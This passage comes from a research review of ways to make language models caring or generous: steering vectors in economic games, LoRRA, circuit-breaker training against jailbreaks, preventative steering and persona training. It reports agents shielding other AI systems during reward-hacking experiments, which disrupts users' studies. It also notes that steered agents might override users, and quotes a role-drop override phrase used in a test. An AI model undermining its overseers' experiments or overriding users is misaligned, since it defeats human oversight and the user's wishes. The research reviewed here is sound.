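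When Zhang and colleagues replaced features associated with emotion words, such as "sad", "hate" and "fun", giving changed little. Replacing features associated with strategy words, such as "zero" and "split", changed it substantially. If this is right, warm language and generous choices depend on different features, and a vector for one may have no effect on the other. But the sorting method made this result more likely, because any feature that matched both lists of words was counted as a strategy feature and left out of the emotion group. The prompt also told the model to reply with a single integer, which left little room for emotion features to affect the reply.

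Zhang and colleagues also calculated the model's gift from its next-token probabilities, without needing a finished answer. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept the valid amounts, and averaged them weighted by probability. If "50" has a probability of 0.6, "0" has 0.2, and the other tokens aren't valid amounts, the gift is 0.6 × 50 / 0.8, or $37.50. This method picks up small shifts that a single written answer would hide, but it can also return a sensible number when the model has stopped making sense.

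*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tests steering in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. It measures the probability of the word for cooperating relative to the word for defecting. Steering with a strength of 10 raised this from 0.38 to 0.82. At −20 the measure was 0.04, but the text the model wrote was a string of non-English characters. The paper therefore treats the extreme strengths as stress tests and limits its claims to the probabilities.

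### Generosity, trust or a fair split

Zhang and colleagues turned the 655 labelled features into a steering vector and used it with a prompt that described the model only as a "decision maker". In the Dictator Game, adding the vector moved giving towards an even split, and subtracting it moved giving towards zero. They then tried the same vector in games they hadn't used to derive it.

The best-known result comes from the Trust Game, in which the model has $100 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner may return some of it. On average, the model sent 16.4% of the money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted.

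This is a large effect, but sending more money isn't always generous. If the model sends *x* dollars and the partner returns a fraction *r* of the tripled sum, the model ends up with

$$100 - x + 3rx$$

which grows with *x* whenever *r* is more than a third. A completely selfish player who expects to get half back should send everything. The vector may therefore have made the model more optimistic about its partner instead of more generous. These are at least partly different things inside a model. *Persona Vectors in Games* built one vector for altruism and another for expecting altruism from others, and the second had a larger effect on the model's predictions of what another player would give.

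The Public Goods Game is better evidence of costly helping. Each of four players has $20 and receives half of the group's total contributions. Contributing a dollar costs the contributor a net 50 cents, whatever the others do, and gives each of the other three 50 cents. Adding the vector raised contributions in this game too.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $100, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the model, as the second player, for the lowest offer it would accept. Adding the "generous" vector raised this minimum. But rejecting an offer of $20 costs the responder $20 and the proposer $80, so a responder who simply cared about the proposer would accept almost anything. Holding out for more looks like a demand for fairness, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effects as "generous or fairness-oriented".

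The vector may even represent a preference for equal splits. That would explain the even split in the Dictator Game, the 43.2% in the Trust Game and the higher minimum in the Ultimatum Game. To check that the vector doesn't just inflate numbers, Zhang and colleagues applied it while the model solved three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and none of them asks the model to divide a sum between people. A better check would be a game in which a caring player wouldn't split the money equally, for instance because the other player needs $90 for medicine and the model needs nothing.

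Researchers disagree about whether accepting or rejecting a low offer is altruistic. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B and labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". When told to be altruistic, their model accepted offers as low as 10 tokens out of 100, compared with about 30 without the instruction. Steering towards "altruism" in this study should therefore have the opposite effect in this game to steering towards "generosity" in the other.

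Accepting a low offer fits care for the proposer better, but the way Fan and colleagues trained their probe raises another doubt. They varied the size of the offer and labelled each trial by the model's decision, so most of the "altruistic" trials were probably those with large offers. A probe could therefore do well by detecting offer size. Steering with it did move the acceptance threshold, to targets between 30 and 60 tokens. A prompt with six worked examples moved the threshold between roughly 10 and 40, depending on how many of the examples accepted. Fan and colleagues conclude that strong prompting is competitive with steering for altruism, but not for risk-taking, where prompts gave them little control.

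### Giving more than half

*Persona Vectors in Games* has the clearest example of a model giving away more than half. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with a strength of 3 raised its giving in the Dictator Game from $15 to $55. The steering vector came from a description of altruism as helping others, "often at a cost or risk to the speaker". Steering also increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and raised the compensation the model offered in an "Apology Game", where the model had previously cost the other player $100.

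Steering also changed the model's language. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per reply at a strength of 3, compared with 0.02 without steering. Sometimes the language changed more than the choice did. In the Apology Game, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings of the replies tripled as the strength rose from 0 to 5, while the amount offered rose by only 50%.

The forgiveness vector made the model's language more forgiving but its choices less so. In one version of the Trust Game, the partner had previously kept everything. At high strengths, the vector made the model write about "rebuilding confidence" and send a cautious sum of about $30. The unsteered model was more willing to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and invest. GPT-4.1-mini still rated the steered replies as highly forgiving, so judging the vector by the ratings alone would have been misleading.

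Subtracting the altruism vector made the model only slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, and beyond that the model gave more in both the Dictator and Ultimatum games. The paper suggests that the model may represent selfishness as a separate direction rather than as the opposite of altruism. As evidence, it reports that telling the model to be selfish produced ratings and activations much like those with no instruction.

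Part of this has a simpler explanation. A model that gives $15 by default can't give much less. The increase at strong negative settings may come from the output becoming incoherent, because random answers would raise such a low average. If a quarter of the replies were random amounts between $0 and $100 and the rest were $10, the average would be $20.

Noise could also explain part of the rise to $55 under positive steering, since random amounts average $50. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the model's stated reasons changed in the expected way and subtracting the vector did not have a similar effect. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control, but the study doesn't report one.

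Subtracting the vector worked well for Zhang and colleagues, whose Llama model gave nearly half by default and so had room to give much less. The word "generous" raised Llama's giving by less than three points, so the difference between the generous and selfish prompts comes mostly from the model becoming more selfish. Qwen's vector mostly captures a shift toward altruism, because instructions to be selfish barely changed that model's behavior. Each model moved most easily away from its own default. If this pattern is general, adding an altruism vector will have the least effect on a model that is already generous.

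### From games to agents' work

In all these games the model answers once, usually with a single number, about a stranger it won't interact with again. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to search the web or run code. Steering an agent with a care vector would affect every step, including the many where nobody needs help.

Steering can change what an agent does. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector for autonomy raised the share of an agent's tool calls that ran code from 0% to 48%. But the vectors for five supposedly different traits all mostly changed how independently the agent acted. The persistence vector, for example, changed the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and the measure of persistence by only 0.52. Care was not among the five traits, but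 a care vector could have the same problem. If a steered agent paused its work to help someone, it would be hard to tell whether the vector had made it more caring or just more inclined to pause, as with Cadile's coins.

The right steering strength may also be harder to find in a long task. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that steering a model's emotions affected how agents behaved over several steps, but that the effects did not simply increase with the emotion's intensity. A strength that works in a one-shot game might therefore be too high or too low for a long task.

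Games may still be informative about work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses them to predict how well teams of models perform on scientific tasks. In one game, ten players can each take up to 10 units from a shared pool of 100, and whatever is left is tripled and divided equally. A player who takes one more unit gains a net 0.7, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. A model that takes less in this game might also leave enough of a shared computing budget for the next team. But a link between a model's habits in games and its performance at work wouldn't show that steering those habits improves that performance.

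Some studies have tested whether agents help others when doing so means giving something up, but without steering their activations. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) examines text adventure games in which a player can score points by behaving badly. An instruction to be good reduced an agent's ethical violations while its score stayed about the same. The agent gave up very little, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents will make sacrifices.

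*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how often agents protect other AI systems that they have to put through impossible tasks. They did so in 3% of cases when the user was studying reward hacking (scoring well by cheating), 33% when the user was studying emotional instability, and 43% when the user was only curious. The most common protection was to give the other system a way to leave, which disrupts the experiment relatively little. The differences between these rates matter more than the totals, because the same agents were far more protective when the user was curious than when the user was studying a safety question. A one-shot game with a fixed prompt would not detect this.

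The travel-booking benchmark in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a ready-made test. A user asks for, say, an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The agent searches a list of real attractions, checks availability and buys tickets. The bullfight best matches the request, but there are harmless alternatives, such as a flamenco show. A program checks which ticket the agent bought, so warm language can't improve the score.

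None of the ten models did better than the 65% that random booking would achieve. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored only 19%. Random booking is a demanding standard, though, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the request best. An agent that was indifferent to animals and chose only the best match would score far below 65%.

The results also varied widely between attractions. The agents avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to do better where the harm to animals had received more publicity, which suggests they had learned which activities are controversial more than how to weigh an animal's interests.

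When Brazilek and colleagues changed the system prompt to describe an ethical travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, the models' scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, 48 on average. That single prompt change is a baseline for judging a steering vector. The benchmark is public, so researchers could run it on a steered open model and compare the effect of steering with that of the prompt.

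Researchers would also have to decide who should give something up. In the Dictator Game, the model gives away money that the prompt says is its own. A travel agent that skips the bullfight gives up part of what the user asked for, and the user won't know what it skipped unless it tells them. A vector that raised the benchmark score might also make an agent quicker to override its users when nobody would be harmed, so a fair test would also need ordinary bookings that involve no animals.

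## Training the weights to hold caring representations

Researchers have used representation training to make small models more honest and harder to misuse. But a short search found no published work that uses it for empathy, kindness or generosity, so using it for care is still a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from other traits.

### LoRRA, step by step

LoRRA stands for low-rank representation adaptation. Zou and colleagues begin with ordinary instructions and answers from a general-purpose data set that has nothing to do with the trait. Each round of training then has five steps:

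1. Put one instruction and its answer into three templates: a plain one, one that asks for the trait (for honesty, "Give a truthful answer") and one that asks for the opposite.
2. Run a frozen copy of the model on all three, and record the activations over the answer's tokens at the chosen layers.
3. Subtract the "opposite" activation from the "trait" activation, multiply the difference by α and add it to the plain activation. The result is the target.
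4. Run the model in training on the plain version, and measure how far its activation is from the target.
5. Adjust the trainable weights to shorten that distance.

The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert\, r_{\text{new}}(x) - \big[\, r_{\text{old}}(x) + \alpha\,\big(r_{\text{old}}(x^{+}) - r_{\text{old}}(x^{-})\big)\big] \big\rVert$$

where *r*_old gives the frozen copy's activation, *r*_new gives the activation of the model in training, and *x*, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the plain, "trait" and "opposite" versions of the text.

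Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the topic and one for concern about the reader. The frozen copy gives (4, 3) for the plain text, and the activations for the two opposed prompts differ by (0, 1). With α at 2, the target is (4, 3) + 2(0, 1) = (4, 5). The activation starts at a distance of 2 from the target, and if training moves it to (4.2, 4.4), the distance falls to about 0.63. The topic number barely changes because its target is still 4.

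The trainable weights form an adapter, a small addition to the model's existing weight matrices. In Llama-2-7B, one of these matrices is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRRA keeps this matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 numbers. To train for honesty, the team put adapters on two matrices in each of five layers, so training adjusted about 655,000 numbers in a model with 7 billion. Training took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each.

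LoRRA uses the same answer, word for word, in all three templates, so the difference in activations can't come from caring answers being longer or using warmer words, as it could with the empathy vectors. The difference can still include anything else the model associates with the instruction, such as a prediction that warm words will follow.

LoRRA's target also depends on the input. A fixed vector for gentleness is wrong for a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. But a model told to care might process that parent's message with more urgency, and LoRRA would then train the model towards urgency on that message. This is a guess about how LoRRA would work for care.

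LoRRA kept much of the benefit of steering for honesty. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 35.9% on TruthfulQA without intervention, 42.4% with a fixed vector, and 54.0% when the researchers recomputed the vector for every input. Recomputing more than triples the compute needed to run the model. With LoRRA, the model scored 47.5% and needed almost no extra compute, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from recomputing.

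Zou and colleagues came closest to training care in an experiment on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games. The opposed prompts described a character as "power-seeking and immoral" or "power-averse and moral". Training away from immorality lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 96.6 to 92.4, with little or no loss of game points. Training towards immorality raised the smaller model's score to 110.0 but the larger one's only to 97.6.

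These are averages over 30 games, published without error margins, and the changes are small. A player can also do less harm without helping anybody. Still, the experiment shows that training on activations can affect choices as well as wording, and its prompts would be easy to rewrite for care. Zou and colleagues list AIs with "compassionate empathy" among their long-term goals.

### Training towards a fixed direction

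Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, trained a ready-made honesty vector into Llama-2-13b-chat. The loss depends on the cosine between the activation *h* and the vector *v*:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5 \times \frac{1 - \cos(h, v)}{2}$$

If *v* is (0, 1), the activation (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.6 and a loss of 0.1. At LoRRA's target of (4, 5), the loss would still be about 0.05. The loss reaches zero only when the first number is zero, and by then the model has lost the topic altogether. Ackerman therefore added an ordinary text loss at a lower weight to stop the output from degenerating.

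Ackerman trained the model on true-or-false questions with one-letter answers, then tested it on 21 open-ended prompts that gave it a reason to lie. In one, a customer asks a travel agent, who earns a large commission, whether a resort has had complaints. GPT-4 compared each of the trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Model | New answer more honest | Original more honest | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
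| Steered with the honesty vector | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Trained on text alone | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| Trained on the vector and text | 76% | 10% | 14% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. A direct comparison over 41 prompts, including 20 moral dilemmas, separated the vector-trained model from the one trained on text alone but did not clearly separate it from the steered one.

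That text-trained model is a weak baseline because it was trained only to write "A" or "B". A model trained on honest paragraphs would have been a fairer comparison. But the vector-trained model was trained on the same one-letter answers and still became more honest in full paragraphs. This is the best evidence so far that a trait held in the activations will appear in situations that training didn't cover.

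Ackerman also reports that too much training produced gibberish, and that the trained models seemed more sensitive than the original to small changes in the prompt. The honesty-trained model answered questions about white lies with a "compulsive earnestness". A model trained the same way on warmth might compulsively comfort people who only want a train time.

### Representation rerouting

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that moves activations away from their original values, whereas LoRRA moves them towards a target. The method was meant to stop a model from completing harmful replies, such as instructions for making a weapon, regardless of how a user had tricked it into starting them.

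Representation rerouting uses two data sets. The circuit breaker set contains text that the model should become unable to continue, in this case harmful requests and replies written by an uncensored language model. For models that already refuse such requests, the researchers often deleted the request and kept the reply, because the request would have triggered a refusal and hidden the activations they wanted to change. The retain set contains text that the model should process exactly as before, including ordinary conversations, requests that look dangerous but aren't, and, for Llama-3-8B, examples of proper refusals.

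Each set has its own loss. For a harmful text *x*ₛ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, r_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The loss therefore penalises the new activation for pointing in a similar direction to the old one, and stops once the two are at right angles. For a text *x*ᵣ from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the old and new activations:

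$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r_{\text{old}}(x_r) - r_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, *c*ₛ𝓛ₛ + *c*ᵣ𝓛ᵣ, and the weights change along the way. At step *t* out of *T*,

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

In this formula, α scales the whole loss and is unrelated to steering strength. For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and *T* was 150. The rerouting weight fell from about 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the retain weight rose from about 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training therefore mainly disrupts the harmful activations at first, then puts increasing weight on repairing any damage to the rest.

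Suppose the old activation for a harmful text is (4, 3), which has length 5. The table shows the loss for four possible new activations of the same length.

| New activation | Cosine with (4, 3) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −4) | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −1 | 0 |

A move to (3, 4) is too small to avoid the penalty. The other three moves all give the same loss, although they have little in common. With 4,096 numbers instead of two, the new activation could go in an enormous range of directions, and the loss would be the same for all of them.

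This hardly matters for dangerous requests, because the researchers aimed to send harmful activations towards "incoherent or refusal representations", and either will keep a user from getting the instructions. Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B. Scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%. One attack, which writes the opening words of a harmful reply and lets the model continue, succeeded 84.9% of the time against the original Llama model and 3.3% of the time against the rerouted one. Training took 20 minutes on a single processor.

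Out of 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, the original Llama model refused 11 and the rerouted one refused 31. To count these refusals, Zou and colleagues had to check for improbable text as well as the usual refusal phrases, which suggests that some of the rerouted model's "refusals" were unreadable.

The protection also depended on which categories of harm were in the circuit breaker set. Training on one category worked best against that category, and training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, generalized to other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

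### What a version for care would need

The obvious adaptation, replacing the harmful replies with callous ones, could go badly wrong with the original loss. If someone writes that their mother has died and the model begins a callous reply, rerouting might turn the rest into a refusal or gibberish, which would be no better for the person reading it. In the toy example, if the second number stands for concern, (−3, 4) and (3, −4) have opposite amounts of concern but the same loss of zero.

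A version for care would therefore need a destination. Zou and colleagues mention the possibility of sending activations in a meaningful direction, such as one for refusal, but leave it to future work. One way to do this would combine LoRRA's target with the two data sets of rerouting:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\big\lVert r_{\text{new}}(x_s) - \big(r_{\text{old}}(x_s) + \alpha v\big)\big\rVert + c_r\,\big\lVert r_{\text{new}}(x_r) - r_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\rVert$$

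Here *x*ₛ is a callous reply, *v* is a caring direction and *x*ᵣ is an example of behavior the model should keep. The activation (4, 3) would have to move to (4, 5). Moving it to (−3, 4) or (3, −4) would not work.

**Examples of callousness.** Most chat models seldom write callous replies, so the researchers would have to get them from a less restrained model or write them by hand. Deleting the user's message, as in the circuit breaker set, wouldn't work as well here because whether a reply is callous can depend on that message. For example, "You'll get over it" is callous after a bereavement but friendly after a lost football match. The set should also include warm replies that exploit the reader, such as a sympathetic message urging a lonely pensioner to send money. If every example is cold, training will teach the model to avoid coldness but not exploitation.

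The target direction for care could come from opposed prompts, as in LoRRA, or from labelled replies. Either would have to contrast care with indifference rather than cruelty, since a model can become less cruel without becoming attentive to anyone. Ha and colleagues' results also suggest that a single target, like a single steering vector, could increase warmth much more than understanding.

A retain set would have to preserve the model's frankness and skill. It should include doctors giving bad news plainly, tutors pointing out mistakes, emergency instructions, refusals, and plenty of code and mathematics. The most useful examples would probably be frank replies that resemble callous ones. For instance, "Your essay doesn't answer the question, so start again from paragraph three" belongs in the retain set, while "This is hopeless, why did you bother?" belongs with the callous replies. Without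 such pairs, the model could easily learn that all criticism is callous.

The researchers would also have to decide when the training should apply. A loss on callous text changes the model mainly when it starts writing something callous, and may do nothing for a reply that is merely bland. LoRRA's loss on ordinary text pushes every reply towards care, including replies about spreadsheets. LoRRA's approach seems closer to what people want from a disposition, but it also has more opportunity to do damage.

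It may be possible to catch callous replies without retraining the model. Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and ran a small probe on its activations, stopping any reply that the probe flagged as harmful. On five of the tests with Llama-3-8B, average compliance was 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with rerouting, compared with 32.6% for the original model. A similar probe could flag a callous draft so that the model writes another. This would filter the model's replies without making the model more caring.

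A trial would need to compare the adapter with at least two others. One would be trained towards a random direction of the same length, because without it, care would be hard to tell from general disruption. The other would be trained on caring text, to show whether working on activations achieves anything beyond what training on text does.

### Steering during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for a purpose unrelated to its character can still change its character. Preventative steering tries to stop this by adding the vector for an *unwanted* trait during training and removing it afterwards.

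Adding a callousness vector during training can keep a model from becoming more callous. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of curt support tickets, and fitting them requires a callousness of 3 in a model that starts at 0. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they supply the 3. If the trainer adds a vector that supplies the 3 at every step, training doesn't push the weights to become more callous. When the vector is removed after training, the model is still at 0. If the vector added 5 instead, training would shift the weights by −2 to compensate, and the model would end up less callous than it began.

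Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method while teaching Qwen2.5-7B a thousand facts about recent events. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but it also raised its hallucination score, because a model that has seen neither can't tell new facts from made-up ones. Preventative steering at a strength of 1.25 returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the hallucination vector after training reduced hallucination by the same amount but lowered accuracy to 37%.

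They also found what looks like overshoot. On ordinary medical data, which doesn't encourage bad traits, steering towards sycophancy and hallucination during training lowered both scores from their normal level to about zero.

The method works less well on data that strongly teaches the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, the models showed the trait in 89 to 100% of tests. With the strongest steering they tried, the models were still sycophantic in 28 to 76% of tests and hallucinated in 70 to 95%. They steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain part of the difference. Each result comes from a single run.

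In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector reduced compliance with harmful requests, which it wasn't supposed to change, much more than it reduced hallucination. Compliance fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data had damaged the model's refusals and that steering mostly counteracted this. The change happened to be beneficial, but tests of hallucination and general knowledge alone would not have revealed it.

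Nobody seems to have tried preventative steering with a callousness vector. It looks promising, since it needs only a vector and a training run the company was going to do anyway. But if the callous examples used to build the vector were also short, the vector would supply brevity during training, and the model would not learn the brevity the company wanted it to learn from its tickets.

Developers could also easily get the sign of the vector wrong. They might add a *caring* vector during fine-tuning to build in care. By the same reasoning, the weights would then have to supply less of the care themselves, and the finished model could be colder than one trained without the vector.

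A trainer can use a steering vector to teach a model a trait by applying the vector while the model generates replies and switching it off for the weight update. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of replies at different steering strengths, for example −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Each reply gets a reward for being correct plus a bonus proportional to its steering strength. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the replies that scored above the group's average.

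Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the bonus equals the steering strength. A correct reply steered at 0.3 earns 1.3, a correct one at −0.3 earns 0.7, and a wrong one at 0.3 earns 0.3. The model therefore learns the trait mainly from replies that are also right. Steering helps most when the unsteered model rarely shows the behaviour, because reinforcement learning can't reward something that never happens.

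Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report better control than several rival methods, with equal or better accuracy, on four behaviours such as expressing confidence and giving expert explanations, but they did not test care. The bonus would be a weak point in training for care because it depends on how strongly the trainer steered the reply, not on what the reply says. If the caring vector also made replies longer or more flattering, training would reward those changes too. The other half of the reward depends on having a correct answer, which questions about care seldom have.

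### Training the intervention, and other losses

Researchers can train what they add to a model's activations instead of training the model itself. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte train the steering to imitate the effect of a prompt. They got their training replies from the persona-vector recipe. One of their traits, "apathetic", is close to callousness, but they used it only to choose settings and ran their tests on evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

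*The Geometry of Persona* (2025) uses a trained encoder to find a set of directions for personality that is meant to be separate from reasoning. The steering vector is a difference of means within those directions. The paper claims that steering leaves the logic of the text intact, but its model had only 0.5 billion parameters.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) warns that vectors for different traits often interfere when added together, because the first one changes the activations that the next was built for. It proposes adding them in sequence, adapting each one to those before it. Feng and colleagues had found that sums of personality vectors usually work as expected, so the interference may depend on which traits are combined and how strongly. Anyone combining three empathy vectors would have reason to test for interference.

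Researchers studying empathy have mostly trained models on text. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses a rank-8 adapter, as LoRRA does, but trains it on highly empathic replies and then on pairs of better and worse ones. The two methods could therefore produce adapters of the same shape trained on quite different errors. *From Measurement to Expertise* (2025) uses separate adapters for different kinds of task, so that a model can show as much empathy as users want in each. This is a sensible way to address the spreadsheet problem, and researchers could try it with a loss on activations.

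Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues use a different loss on activations in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). The loss trains a model to represent itself and others more similarly, and they tested its effect on deception.

The closest published use of such a loss for empathy is in *Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (2024). It trains language models to compare personal stories by moving the stories' internal representations closer together if people would empathise with them in similar ways, and further apart if not. Two stories about very different events, such as a failed exam and a lost job, could therefore have similar representations. This trains a model to recognise what people have in common, which a caring model would need to do, but the loss does not depend on whether the model acts on what it recognises.

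## Whether the trait holds under pressure and over long conversations

A character trained into a model is harder to override than one set by a prompt, at least in small models. Steering is less reliable than training, but it has kept a model compassionate through ten turns with a distressed user despite instructions to be dismissive. Nobody seems to have tested a model trained to be loving in a conversation of that length, so there is no direct comparison of the methods for extended support.

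### How each method loses the trait

A later message such as "drop the act" can override a prompt. A long conversation may also dilute it, because attention divides a fixed total among the earlier tokens. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but if one did, a 200-token instruction to be kind would get half of it in a 400-token conversation and 2% in a 10,000-token one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes this kind of decay as one suspected cause of persona drift, a gradual departure from an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself.

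The instruction can also lose its priority over users' messages. Developers normally give it that priority by putting it in the system prompt, the text that opens the conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines what happens to an agent when its persona no longer has that priority but remains visible in the conversation.

The experimenter's code adds the steering vector at every token, so no message can remove it. A message can still shift the activations in the opposite direction, though, and a fixed vector doesn't get stronger to compensate. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports that a persona supplied as a fixed list of 384 numbers faded as the dialogue grew, and replies became more generic. Those numbers summarised a backstory of about 200 tokens, so the effect of a vector for a single trait may last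 longer.

Training stores a character in the model's weights, so the model shows it by default. An instruction can still override that character for a while, and later fine-tuning can change it by changing the weights.

### Training a loving persona

Maiya and colleagues report that large AI companies use character training to shape their assistants. Anthropic trains for traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, using a version of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own replies against written principles. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a document that lists desired behaviour. Neither company has disclosed its full procedure, so Maiya and colleagues built an open one and published it in November 2025.

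The constitution for the "loving" persona has ten statements. One begins "I express genuine care, compassion, and kindness in all interactions". In others, the persona promises to avoid harshness and judgment and to convey quiet optimism even on difficult topics.

Training starts with pairs of replies to the same message. GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher, reads the constitution and replies in character. The small model replies without seeing the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then makes the teacher's reply more likely and the small model's own reply less likely. Its basic loss is

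$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before training. The teacher's reply is *y*_c and the small model's is *y*_r. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds.

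Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the loving reply and halves that of the ordinary one, the loss falls to 0.63. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes in those probabilities can lower the loss much further. The team added two more terms, one to keep the model close to its original behaviour and one to reward the teacher's replies directly.

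The two replies in a pair come from different models, so they differ in more than how loving they are. The small model may also learn GLM's sentence length or the phrases it often uses, much as a steering vector can encode the length of its examples.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts a thousand times each, including requests for a diary entry, a biography and a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The model has the constitution in its prompt while it writes, but the researchers remove it before training on the results, so the model learns to produce the character without the description. This stage is meant to fill in details that the constitution's ten statements leave out, but if the first stage produced an oddly sentimental model, training on that model's diaries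 would reinforce the sentimentality.

In one published example, a user says their grandfather is in hospital and has little time left. The original Llama-3.1-8B expresses sympathy and lists seven suggestions, including palliative care and a talk about funeral wishes. The loving version writes two short paragraphs, says how heavy the news must be and asks which memories of him the user treasures most. This is much more like a friend's reply, but it leaves out palliative care, which might have mattered more to the grandfather.

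Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits the trained models preferred. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice, and GLM 4.5 Air judged from the reply which one it had picked. They used 25,000 replies to give each of 144 traits a chess-style Elo score. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the one-page loving constitution, which gave them much the same character. In Llama, the training also suppressed traits that the constitution doesn't mention, such as arrogance. Training on the "flourishing" persona did the same, but with more emphasis on ethics and less on sycophancy, while the loving persona was gentler and more contemplative.

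### Telling the model to stop role-playing

To test whether the personas were more than role-play, the team gave each model 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to drop any role, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier trained on the models' ordinary replies then predicted which of the eleven personas each new reply expressed. If a loving model went back to sounding like a standard assistant, the classifier would tend to misclassify its replies.

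Models that had only a system prompt often dropped the persona. Steering was much more robust on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly on Qwen2.5-7B. Training scored highest on average across the models, and the self-reflection stage improved it further.

Steering might have done better with more careful tuning. The researchers built each vector from answers to the prompt "please talk about anything" and applied it to about three-quarters of the layers. They set the strengths by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They count this tuning as a disadvantage of steering, which is fair because their training recipe was the same for all three models. But the failure on Qwen may come from one poor vector or setting.

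It is also unclear whether a caring model should pass this test. One instruction is to ignore earlier stylistic instructions, so a prompted model that drops its persona is doing what the user asked. Another is to try very hard to be neutral, so a trained model that stays effusive is ignoring a reasonable request. Someone who writes "please skip the sympathy and tell me how to register a death" wants a short answer. A caring model would give one and still mention a deadline the person might miss.

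The instruction to respond "in a way that feels most like you" is a better test of a default character, because a model can follow it and still give a loving reply. The published scores average all eight instructions, so they don't separate a stable character from a failure to follow instructions.

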